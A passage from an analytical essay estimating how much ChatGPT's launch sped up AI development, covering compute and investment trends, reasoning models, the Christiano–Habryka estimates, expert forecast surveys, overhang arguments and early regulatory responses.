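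However, sustaining this growth in compute costs much more each year, because chips do not get cheaper nearly fast enough to offset a fourfold annual increase. By 2024 or 2025, developers may have needed the money that came in after ChatGPT just to maintain that rate. In that case, the launch could have mattered a lot without speeding up compute growth, because growth would have slowed without it.

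### How long money takes to reach the models

If a company bought more chips because of ChatGPT, a model trained on them would have come out between July and October 2024, 19 to 22 months after the launch. This estimate allows five to eight months to buy the chips, based on when Nvidia's sales jumped, and two months to install them. It then allows five months to develop the model, about as long as Meta needed for LLaMA, and seven months from the end of pre-training to release, as OpenAI took with GPT-4. A company that tested less, or moved chips it already owned from other work, could have released a model by the end of 2023. New data centres take longer, and the largest companies' capital expenditure did not rise sharply until 2024, so much of the effect of that spending would have come in 2025 or later.

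A change in the trend in April 2024, 16 months after the launch, falls within this range. The flat year also fits, because the money had not yet had time to produce better models. The compute estimates fit less well, unless most of the money was spent on research staff, data and experiments.

If investment was the main cause, progress should also have kept speeding up as revenue grew, because more revenue pays for more computing. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Yet the top index score among public models has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by 14 points a year, reaching 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Either the extra money has not yet affected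 the scores, or each further point costs more than the last.

### The rival explanation: reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. ChatGPT's RLHF, by contrast, rewarded answers that people liked.

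If this method caused the acceleration, scores should jump when the first reasoning models appear, then rise faster for reasoning models than for others. The gains should also be largest on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight possible growth curves to earlier models' results on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best fit overall, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

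The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML V2, had not accelerated. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not specially trained them for these conditions. Epoch adds that all three accelerating measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, so progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out any steps. Without those steps, the time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019, and GPT-5.5 can answer questions that take people roughly three minutes. This suggests that the underlying models have improved at a fairly steady pace, and that the faster growth comes largely from their use of written reasoning.

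The dates don't fit this explanation well, because Epoch's interval for the bend ends in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning model came out. The mismatch may be a product of the method, which fits two lines that have to meet. Such lines cannot represent a sudden jump, so the closest fit starts rising before it.

Ordinary models, meaning those without reasoning, also sped up, which is harder to explain. They improved by an average of 6 points a year in Epoch's latest figures, but the growth was uneven. The best of them gained 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then 11.1 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Money from the launch could have caused the second year's growth, which began 15 months after ChatGPT came out, but it could also have been a return to trend. From GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4.5, the average gain was about 6.4 points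 a year, and a line at that rate passes close to GPT-4 and about five points above Claude 3 Opus. Ordinary models therefore fell behind the trend in 2023 and caught up in 2024.

Reasoning models probably explain more of the later rise than anything else does, but not all of it.

### How far reasoning models depended on the launch

Even if reasoning models caused most of the acceleration, ChatGPT could have helped to cause them. The basic idea did not depend on ChatGPT, since researchers at Google had already shown in January 2022 that language models solve problems better when prompted to write out their steps. Training the first reasoning models does not seem to have needed an enormous amount of compute either. Epoch estimates that the reinforcement learning for o3, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model of April 2025, took about a tenth as much compute as its pre-training.

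DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is stronger evidence. Epoch estimates that its total training compute was about a fifth of GPT-4's, and about 15% of that was used for the stage that taught it to reason. Yet it scored more than 13 points higher. But it came out four months after o1-preview, so DeepSeek already knew the approach could work. The estimate also leaves out failed experiments, and finding a method usually takes more of them than copying one.

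OpenAI has not published what it spent on developing o1. The company had far more money, staff and chips in 2023 and 2024 than before the launch, and could afford to run many experiments at once. But Microsoft was already negotiating a large investment before ChatGPT came out. The underlying models were also not especially expensive by then. Dario Amodei has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is less than Stability AI raised in October 2022. Someone would probably have trained a reasoning model without the post-launch money, though perhaps somewhat later. The money probably mattered more for improving these models quickly after 2024, when developers began using much more compute for reinforcement learning.

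That could make the faster growth temporary. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Matheus Popst suggested that companies were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. *METR time horizons now 10x year* likewise predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Epoch's data up to September 2026 show no slowdown.

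### Whether the longer trend simply continued

The remaining possibility is that the underlying trend did not change and a fast year merely followed a slow one. The best scores should then scatter around a single line. METR's original results looked like that up to early 2025, and the training compute estimates do too, but the index scores do not. A straight line from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 passes about 12 points above the best model of February 2024, a gap of more than a year's growth at the average rate. A steady trend therefore describes training compute reasonably well, and possibly the models' abilities without written reasoning, but it describes their overall scores poorly.

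Progress may have sped up again since then. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research but calls that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

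Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. The finding also depends on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth.

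ChatGPT's launch could have contributed at most indirectly to an acceleration that began almost three years later and comes mostly from AI helping to build AI. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Epoch's finding that progress sped up in 2024 has a similar weakness, because the year after GPT-4, when there was little progress, makes up a large part of the period before the speedup.

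## Estimates of the time gained

No one can determine ChatGPT's share of the faster progress of 2024 from a graph, because too many things could have caused that progress. Another approach is to estimate how much the launch increased the resources going into AI, and then how much time the added resources saved. Christiano and Oliver Habryka tried this in January 2023, in the comments under Christiano's essay on RLHF. Their figures are rough, but they are among the few public estimates with any supporting calculations.

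### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka started by guessing that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano thought this figure was too high even before allowing for replaceability. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added $10 billion to OpenAI's valuation, let alone to investment in the company, because investors were also paying for GPT-4, the code-writing model Codex and the image generator DALL-E. He suggested estimating instead how much investment the launch had brought forward, and by how long.

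Part of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding. Habryka meant investment in AI as a whole, and expected most of the increase to come from Google's internal budgets and the wider industry. He guessed that the total was $200–500 billion in 2023, with about $100 billion of it in start-ups and new organisations. He thought this total varied by about 50% between years, and that half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. By that estimate, products accounted for $50–125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that. Habryka considered this share about right for the biggest AI product of the last few years, and said even 40% wouldn't seem crazy.

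This calculation makes the $10 billion look harder to justify than it is, because it treats effects as if they had to add up, when only variances do. If Habryka's 50% is a standard deviation, that standard deviation is $100–250 billion. If products cause half of the variance, a $10 billion effect explains only 0.3–2% of the variance products cause. An effect of that size is therefore easily compatible with these assumptions, although this doesn't show that the launch had one.

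Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high. If each of four large technology companies had invested $50 billion in AI in 2023, paid an average salary of $300,000, and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would have needed about 55,000 people, between a quarter and a half of its staff. The commenter instead guessed $50 billion for the major companies together. With Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups, the total would be $150 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be about 7% of it.

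Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was counting, he was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2–5%. He guessed that this would bring forward the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most work as well as people) by 1–2 weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1–4 weeks, though he admitted he hadn't thought about this much.

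Habryka thought the extra money would speed up AGI more than the average AI investment, because much of it would go directly into building more general AI rather than applications. He therefore gave it 3–5 times the weight of other AI investment, while stressing how uncertain he was. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of 1–2 weeks by that weight gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka also expected the new money to attract more, and allowed for a small chance that the launch had made the race between companies much worse. These considerations raised his estimate to 8–16 weeks.

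In February, after UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users, a commenter who was apparently Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. If the increase also applies to the time gained, his range becomes 12–24 weeks.

The two men thus agreed fairly closely about the money. Most of the gap between their estimates comes from the weighting and the chance they gave to a much worse race, and neither had data on those.

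### What a given increase in investment is worth

Neither man showed how he turned a percentage into weeks. The following calculation is only an illustration, but it shows which assumptions matter. Suppose the inputs to AI development grow by a factor G every year, and AI reaches a certain level when inputs reach a certain amount. If an event raises inputs by a share x and keeps them that much higher from then on, AI reaches that level earlier by

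ln(1 + x) / ln(G) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is simply how long inputs would have taken to grow by x without the event. Diminishing returns don't change the answer, because the formula compares the dates at which the same amount of input arrives, whatever that input achieves.

The table gives the time saved in days.

| Lasting rise in inputs | G = 1.77 | G = 3 | G = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
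| 2% | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 5% | 31 | 16 | 11 |
| 25% | 143 | 74 | 51 |
| 100% | 443 | 230 | 157 |

Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the last column applies if compute is what matters. In that column, a 5% rise saves about 11 days and a doubling saves only about five months. The first column applies to inputs that grow more slowly, as spending and the number of skilled researchers usually do, and a 5% rise in those saves about a month. The same increase saves less time when growth is fast because the industry would soon have reached the higher level anyway.

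Christiano's estimate of 1–2 weeks for a 2–5% rise is close to the middle column. At the same growth rate, Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks would require a lasting rise of about 18–40%, which is possible if one accepts his weighting and adds some effect from the race.

The formula treats money as if it turned directly into inputs. If the extra money mostly raises the price of the same chips and the salaries of the same researchers, inputs grow less than spending and less time is saved.

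### Temporary and lasting changes

How long an increase in spending lasts can matter more than how large it is. Suppose spending triples every year, progress depends on the total spent so far, and the launch adds 5% to spending for one year only. At the end of that year, AI development is about 11 days ahead. Four years later, the total is 81 times larger, so the same extra money puts development only about three hours ahead.

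A lasting increase in the growth rate of inputs saves more time than a one-time increase in their level, because the lead keeps growing. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times today's inputs. If inputs triple every year, that takes 6.3 years. Raising them by 10% once, and keeping them 10% higher, saves about a month. If they instead multiply by 3.3 every year, which adds a further 10% every year, AGI arrives after 5.8 years, six months sooner. The saving would be larger if AGI needed more than 1,000 times today's inputs.

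Christiano said his estimate depended on how fast investment was already growing and how much of that growth was endogenous, meaning caused by earlier investment. If ChatGPT's revenue paid for better models, which then earned more, the launch could have raised the growth rate for years, and an estimate based on a single 2–5% rise would be much too low. If the growth came mainly from cheaper chips and better methods, a single rise is a reasonable way to model the launch.

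### What later spending does to the estimates

Habryka's $10 billion is hard to find in the 2023 totals. Private investment in AI fell that year, as did the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, though both might have fallen further without the launch. However, private investment in generative AI rose by about $22 billion, so an effect of $10 billion on that category is quite believable. This somewhat supports Habryka's decision to give more weight to money that went into building general models.

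Later increases were much larger, with the four companies' capital expenditure rising by $77 billion in 2024 alone. If ChatGPT caused a fifth of that, the launch added about $15 billion that year to capital expenditure alone, and Habryka's dollar figure was too low. But total spending had also grown, so the extra $15 billion would have made 2024 capital expenditure about 8% higher than it would otherwise have been. If inputs triple every year, that is three and a half weeks of growth, which is still within Christiano's range. If ChatGPT caused the entire increase, the same calculation gives 21 weeks, which is more than Habryka's original estimate.

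These figures ignore replaceability, since another popular chatbot would have attracted some of the same money. Christiano's question about how far forward the money moved can be put into a second formula. Suppose inputs grow by a factor G₁ a year until some chatbot becomes popular, and by G₂ afterwards. If the chatbot arrives later by a time d, later AI development falls behind by

d × (1 − ln G₁ / ln G₂).

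The four companies' spending grew by 20% in 2022 and by 55% in 2024. At those rates, waiting 104 days for GPT-4 would have set AI development back by about 61 days, and waiting a year would have set it back by seven months.

Nine weeks is within Habryka's range, but it is probably closer to an upper limit than a best guess for the case where OpenAI waits for GPT-4. The spending figures include warehouses, and the rise in 2024 had causes besides chatbots. Training compute growth did not clearly change around the launch, and if G₁ equals G₂, the formula gives no loss. Even with equal rates, the launch could have had an effect if growth would otherwise have slowed.

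So spending since 2023 doesn't settle the disagreement between the two men, but it does show how much their estimates depend on a replacement arriving soon. If the public had waited a year or more for a popular chatbot, and spending had responded as strongly as the example assumes, both original estimates would be too low.

### An estimate about Anthropic

In another online discussion, in mid-2023, a critic of the AI companies guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by 3–5 months. The critic thought pressure from Anthropic had led OpenAI to release both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier, and expected the effect to compound. Later reports that a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot hurried OpenAI into launching ChatGPT give some support to the claim about ChatGPT. But the estimate is for a world without Anthropic, including its research and later products, and Anthropic would still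 exist if ChatGPT had not launched.

Another participant replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. If GPT-4's release date stayed the same, research would have continued in the meantime, and the leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed for those months. The critic thought the months gained on a product were, if anything, a lower bound, because an earlier release attracts investment and talent earlier and lets AI help with AI research sooner.

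The second formula supports the reply. The loss is smaller than the delay if inputs keep growing during the delay and then grow as fast as they would have without it. The loss could be larger only if the delay slowed growth for a long time afterwards. That could happen if, for example, a failed launch discouraged investors for years, but the critic did not make that argument.

The participants also disagreed about what investors respond to. If investors needed time to react to the excitement about chatbots, an earlier ChatGPT launch would bring later investment forward. But ChatGPT's launch date would matter little once GPT-4 was out if investors responded mainly to how capable the available models were. The participant who replied thought the answer was between these two views, and noted that a later launch would also have delayed policymakers' attention, so anyone who expects regulation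 to slow AI development would need to subtract something from the time gained.

Christiano's estimate for his own work was smaller still. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. When a commenter argued that work others would have done anyway has no net effect, Christiano replied that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

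### Whether experts changed their forecasts

If the launch greatly changed the pace of AI, one might expect researchers' forecasts to have changed too. AI Impacts questioned machine learning researchers for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. It ran a nearly identical survey in October 2023.

Both surveys asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) initially reported that respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2059, which later data cleaning changed to 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a date of 2047 from the 2023 survey. The date had become 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, after moving by only one year between 2016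 and 2022.

Other respondents answered a similar question about when machines could do every occupation, and their estimate moved from 2164 to 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job, yet the two answers in 2023 were 70 years apart, which is a reason not to take any of these dates literally. Grace and colleagues also found that respondents estimated a wait of 17 years when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, but 34 years when asked for the chance by a given year.

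The main questions stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, so wording alone cannot explain the change. The later survey had many more respondents and drew on six publication venues instead of two. But researchers from the original two venues gave answers very similar to those of the full group, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change either. Only 15% of those contacted in 2023 took part, and people who follow AI news may have been more willing to respond, though Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias of this kind.

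Forecasts can also move a long way without any comparable event. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which new respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, close to the 2016 result. But among a small group of 49 people who had also answered in 2016, the date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076.

The change in 2023 is probably real, then, but it does not measure how much ChatGPT sped up AI development. Thirteen years is about 40 to 80 times Habryka's original estimate, and far too much time for a chat page to have saved. Most respondents had presumably learned that AI was further along than they thought, which fits Christiano's view that people had underestimated language models. Many of them would have learned this from GPT-4 by the following spring anyway. The year between the surveys also brought Bard, two versions of Claude and two widely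 publicised open letters about AI risk, and nobody asked respondents which of these had changed their minds.

Forecasts for nearer and more specific tasks changed much less. Of 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, researchers expected 21 earlier than before and 11 later, and the average date became one year earlier. The survey counted a task as feasible if a well-funded laboratory could take less than a year to build a system that does it, whether or not it chose to. A release that revealed existing abilities should therefore have changed these forecasts mainly by informing the researchers.

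People who had already used language models seem to have learned less from ChatGPT. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT*, one person had hardly changed their forecast because they had seen other models, although short timelines now felt more real. Another kept the same forecast for AGI but expected AI short of AGI to transform society sooner. These are only a few answers from people with an unusual interest in the subject.

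Comparing the 2023 results with newer surveys doesn't help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that includes economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters as well as AI scientists, who were asked about the timing of a "rapid AI progress" scenario. Any difference from the 2023 survey could come from the people or the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may also attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field.

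The 2023 survey provides more direct evidence on the effect of funding. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much funding. They asked similar questions about researchers' effort, training data, algorithms and the falling cost of computing. Respondents thought all five had contributed substantially and that cheaper computing had mattered most.

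By the first formula, halving funding would delay progress by 5 to 15 months, depending on the growth rate, or about 4–12% of a decade's progress. "Substantially" sounds like more than that. If the researchers are right, money matters more than the formula implies, perhaps because early funding trains people and attracts further investment. Both men's estimates may then be too low. But the answers varied enormously, and suspiciously many people chose exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

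## Whether a delay would have been made up later

AI developers might have made up much of the time lost by withholding ChatGPT, because models and chips would have kept improving in the meantime. The estimates in weeks don't account for this catching up. The launch also alarmed some people into trying to slow AI down, and a later launch would have postponed their efforts.

### The overhang argument

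A delay would have left an overhang, which is capability that developers could build or release immediately but have not. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, so without ChatGPT the gap between what models could do and what most people thought they could do would have kept widening until somebody launched a good chatbot. Chips would also have kept getting faster, so a company that started working on language models late could have trained a much larger model than the same money bought in 2022.

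Christiano used this argument to defend his own research, writing that "Avoiding RLHF at best introduces an important overhang". A commenter replied that it would still be better if everyone then decided not to rush.

Less than three months after the launch, Sam Altman made a broader case for early release in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). He argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems gives people and governments time to understand them, adapt the economy and write regulations. In a footnote (reproduced in the Alignment Forum thread *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*), he added that many at OpenAI thought the safest future combined short timelines with a slow takeoff, meaning slow progress from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. One reason was that shorter timelines would probably leave less of a compute overhang.

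A commenter in that thread suspected Altman of rationalizing what he had wanted to do anyway, and thought that releasing ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination between companies harder. In his essay, Altman himself named an unsafe race as a possible reason to change OpenAI's release policy.

The actual launch also did little to make progress gradual. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, ChatGPT gave the public only 104 days to use a weaker model first. And a company can release models gradually without a free chat page. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI later described its decision to withhold GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company had released GPT-2 in stages, which is the gradual approach it now recommends.

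### Why a later start might leave less built

The usual reply is that progress depends on demand. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay from August 2023, lists the inputs to better models as hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including enough skilled people in one place. If companies stopped large training runs, demand for nearly all of these would fall, so suppliers would build less and fewer people would enter the field. Many of the steps missed during the pause also have to happen in order, so completing them afterward could take almost as long as it would have without a pause.

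One reader disagreed and calculated how much larger the first training run after a three-year pause might be. If each generation of Nvidia's chips is four times better than the last, a given budget buys 64 times as much computing power after three generations. Equally fast progress in algorithms raises that to an effective 4,096 times, and if companies also become willing to spend eight times as much, the training run is effectively about 32,000 times larger. The essay's author replied that this assumes Nvidia's plans don't depend on how many chips it expects to sell. Other readers thought demand would hold up anyway, because Nvidia also sells to gamers and people would keep using existing models.

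That last point is reasonable for a pause in training, but without ChatGPT far fewer people would have used existing models. Nvidia's data-centre sales also took off only after the launch. A few months' delay would not have affected the H100, which Nvidia was already shipping. A delay of a year or more could have meant fewer chip orders and data centres.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that better AI brings in revenue, investors, researchers and useful data, which help to produce the next model. Developers also learn from each large training run how to do a larger one. Both points make full catch-up less likely. But the essay also says that a company that stops deploying models while still training them keeps learning how to build stronger ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all have kept training without ChatGPT, so they would have had less to catch up on than after a pause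 in training.

A lasting slowdown in compute growth could delay AI progress by years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that METR's time horizons depend on compute, so that halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the horizon. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, it projects that slower compute growth would delay a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. The paper calls this scenario illustrative and the assumption contestable. ChatGPT's absence would have had a comparable effect only if it had slowed compute growth for years, and there is no clear sign that the launch changed that growth rate.

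### A six-month example

Suppose capability rises by one point a month, and all work on it stops for six months. The table shows three ways progress could resume.

| | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 6 | 12 | 24 | None |
| Full catch-up | 0 | 12 | 24 | None |
| Half catch-up | 0 | 9 | 21 | 3 months |
| No catch-up | 0 | 6 | 18 | 6 months |

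With full catch-up, capability rises twice as fast as usual between months 6 and 12. People who make the overhang argument worry about this sudden jump. The jump doesn't happen if there is no catch-up, and the full six-month delay remains.

The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) helps to show what decides between these cases. It assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the laboratory does. A laboratory that starts a year late can then follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research.

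If it goes back to using half, it can make up some of the lost time. Suppose that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research, and that the programme would have taken 18 months without interruption. After a six-month stop it ends in month T, where

2^(T/12) = 2^(6/12) + 2^(18/12) − 1.

This gives T ≈ 20.4, so the programme finishes about 2.4 months late. If computing power grows at half its usual rate during the stop and at the full rate afterwards, the delay is about 4.1 months. If computing power does not grow during the stop, it is the full six months. The amount of catch-up therefore depends on whether companies keep buying chips while they wait, which is what the two sides disagree about.

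Research would have continued without ChatGPT, so the leading companies would have lost less than these figures suggest. But the public could still have seen a large jump, because if OpenAI had launched its first chatbot six months late, it would have used the best model it had by then.

Waiting can also change who is ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that initially needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. After both observe a 24-month pause, it needs less than six months, because knowledge spreads in the meantime. OpenAI would not have paused, so a delay would have helped its rivals less than in the model, though companies might have kept publishing more of their research than they did.

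### Pauses in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for catch-up growth in several hundred graphs of technological progress. A technology counted only if it had a clear upward trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back towards the old trend, driven by inputs that had kept improving.

The closest match to a delay that was later made up was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it did not rise much until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, the record rose extremely quickly for two years. Even then it did not quite reach the old trend, and progress soon stopped again. The capacity of optical cables also stalled and then caught up, but it stalled because of a technical problem that needed three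 improvements at once.

AI Impacts suggests that a ban drives away investors and talent, and that governments rarely lift one completely. It also notes that racing cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, whereas AI is a major market for advanced chips. A pause in AI would therefore slow progress in chips, its main input, much more than a pause in car racing slowed progress in jet engines.

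In the LessWrong thread *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one reader proposed warships as a counterexample. A 1922 treaty limited battleship construction until 1936, and by the reader's count American aircraft carrier strength then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. The study's author investigated and found a possible overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers, and came to distrust the data. Another participant objected that the United States built carriers because it was at war, and would have done so without any treaty.

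A more basic objection, from a reader of AI Impacts, is that many technologies may show no overhang because their progress is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may mainly need more computing, which gets cheaper during a pause. The study is also fairly weak evidence because outside events seldom interrupt a technology's development and then stop affecting it. It still suggests that full catch-up is a poor default assumption.

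### Attempts to slow AI down

Three responses in 2023 could have slowed AI development. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. On 1–2 November Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

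The fourth was a change to the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The original draft mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and barely covered models with many uses. The version that negotiators agreed in December 2023 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

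The pause letter probably owed more to GPT-4 than to ChatGPT. It came out eight days after GPT-4 and called for a pause on training more powerful models. Public alarm also seems to have grown some time after ChatGPT's launch. In January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, the editors of the magazine Asterisk still expected their main task to be convincing people outside a small community that AI was dangerous. Within a couple of months they noticed a "vibe shift", around when the new Bing and GPT-4 came out. Both would probably have been released without ChatGPT, though some of the shift may still have been a slow reaction to ChatGPT.

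If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, the letter and the extinction statement would probably have followed within a few months of their actual dates. The effect of a longer delay is harder to judge. Any popular chatbot would have drawn attention to AI, but campaigners and scientists helped to turn that attention into concern about catastrophe. Politicians could have seen a helpful, harmless chatbot and held a summit on innovation. A game-like product such as Character.AI might have frightened even fewer people.

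The European rules depended most on the launch date. On 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT launched, EU governments adopted a position that covered general-purpose AI. They had not drafted it in response to ChatGPT, but they left most of the detailed requirements for the Commission to settle later. The European Parliament added much more specific duties in June 2023. A chatbot launched in March 2023 would have been in time to influence that vote. One launched in 2024 might have come after negotiators had finished the law, and amending it would have taken years.

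### Whether the alarm was only postponed

Critics of OpenAI argue that the company deserves little credit for alerting people to the dangers of AI. They say that without ChatGPT, another product would have frightened the public later but at a similar stage of AI development, leaving governments about as much time to respond. In their view, however, the time lost to the race ChatGPT started cannot be recovered.

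This argument treats the two effects differently, which needs justifying because a later chatbot that caused the alarm could also have started the race. One possible reason is that alarm depends mainly on what models can do, while a race depends on how long companies have been spending money. A strong model launched late could cause the missing alarm within weeks, but nobody can build two years' worth of data centres in that time. The argument is therefore strongest if developers catch up slowly.

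Whether a delay would have been made up later also depends on what limits AI progress. If cheaper computing alone determines when AI becomes very powerful, an early chatbot gives the public more warning without bringing that date closer. If progress also depends on new ideas and how many people are looking for them, publicity brings the date closer. Both matter in practice, so the launch probably gave the public more warning but also made very powerful AI arrive somewhat sooner.

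Christiano thought that bringing forward an awakening to AI like the one ChatGPT caused by a week would do no major harm and might even be good, because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce AI risk. By the same reasoning, extra months in 2022 were less valuable than extra months in 2024, when governments had safety institutes and researchers had better models to study.

The pace of releases may also have affected public concern. ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 arrived within four months. A slower series might have let people get used to each product without much concern, or a single larger jump might have frightened them more. Supporters of the overhang argument should expect the larger jump, and so more alarm as well as faster progress after a late launch.

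### Whether any of the measures slowed development

There is no public evidence that any of the four measures delayed a leading model. No major laboratory announced a pause in response to the March letter, and Musk, who signed it, had founded xAI that month. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he did not credit the letter, and OpenAI had only just released GPT-4. The best models improved very little over the following year, but the time that new chips and training runs take is enough to explain this.

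The extinction statement contained no specific request. At Bletchley, companies agreed to let governments test new models, but the arrangement was voluntary and did not require them to delay a release. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, too late to affect the models of 2023 and 2024, and they do not limit how much computing power a company may use. Testing and paperwork may have slowed developers somewhat since then, though probably too little to show up in noisy measures of capability.

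If governments ever enforce a slowdown in AI development, they may rely on the testing institutes and legal powers they began to build in 2023. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* now supports an organisation that would help the world coordinate, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Gan cites a 2026 proposal by Amodei to slow capability gains, which Amodei thinks could give safety work another year or two. Even a few months' slowdown would be longer than most estimates of how far ChatGPT's launch brought AI development forward.
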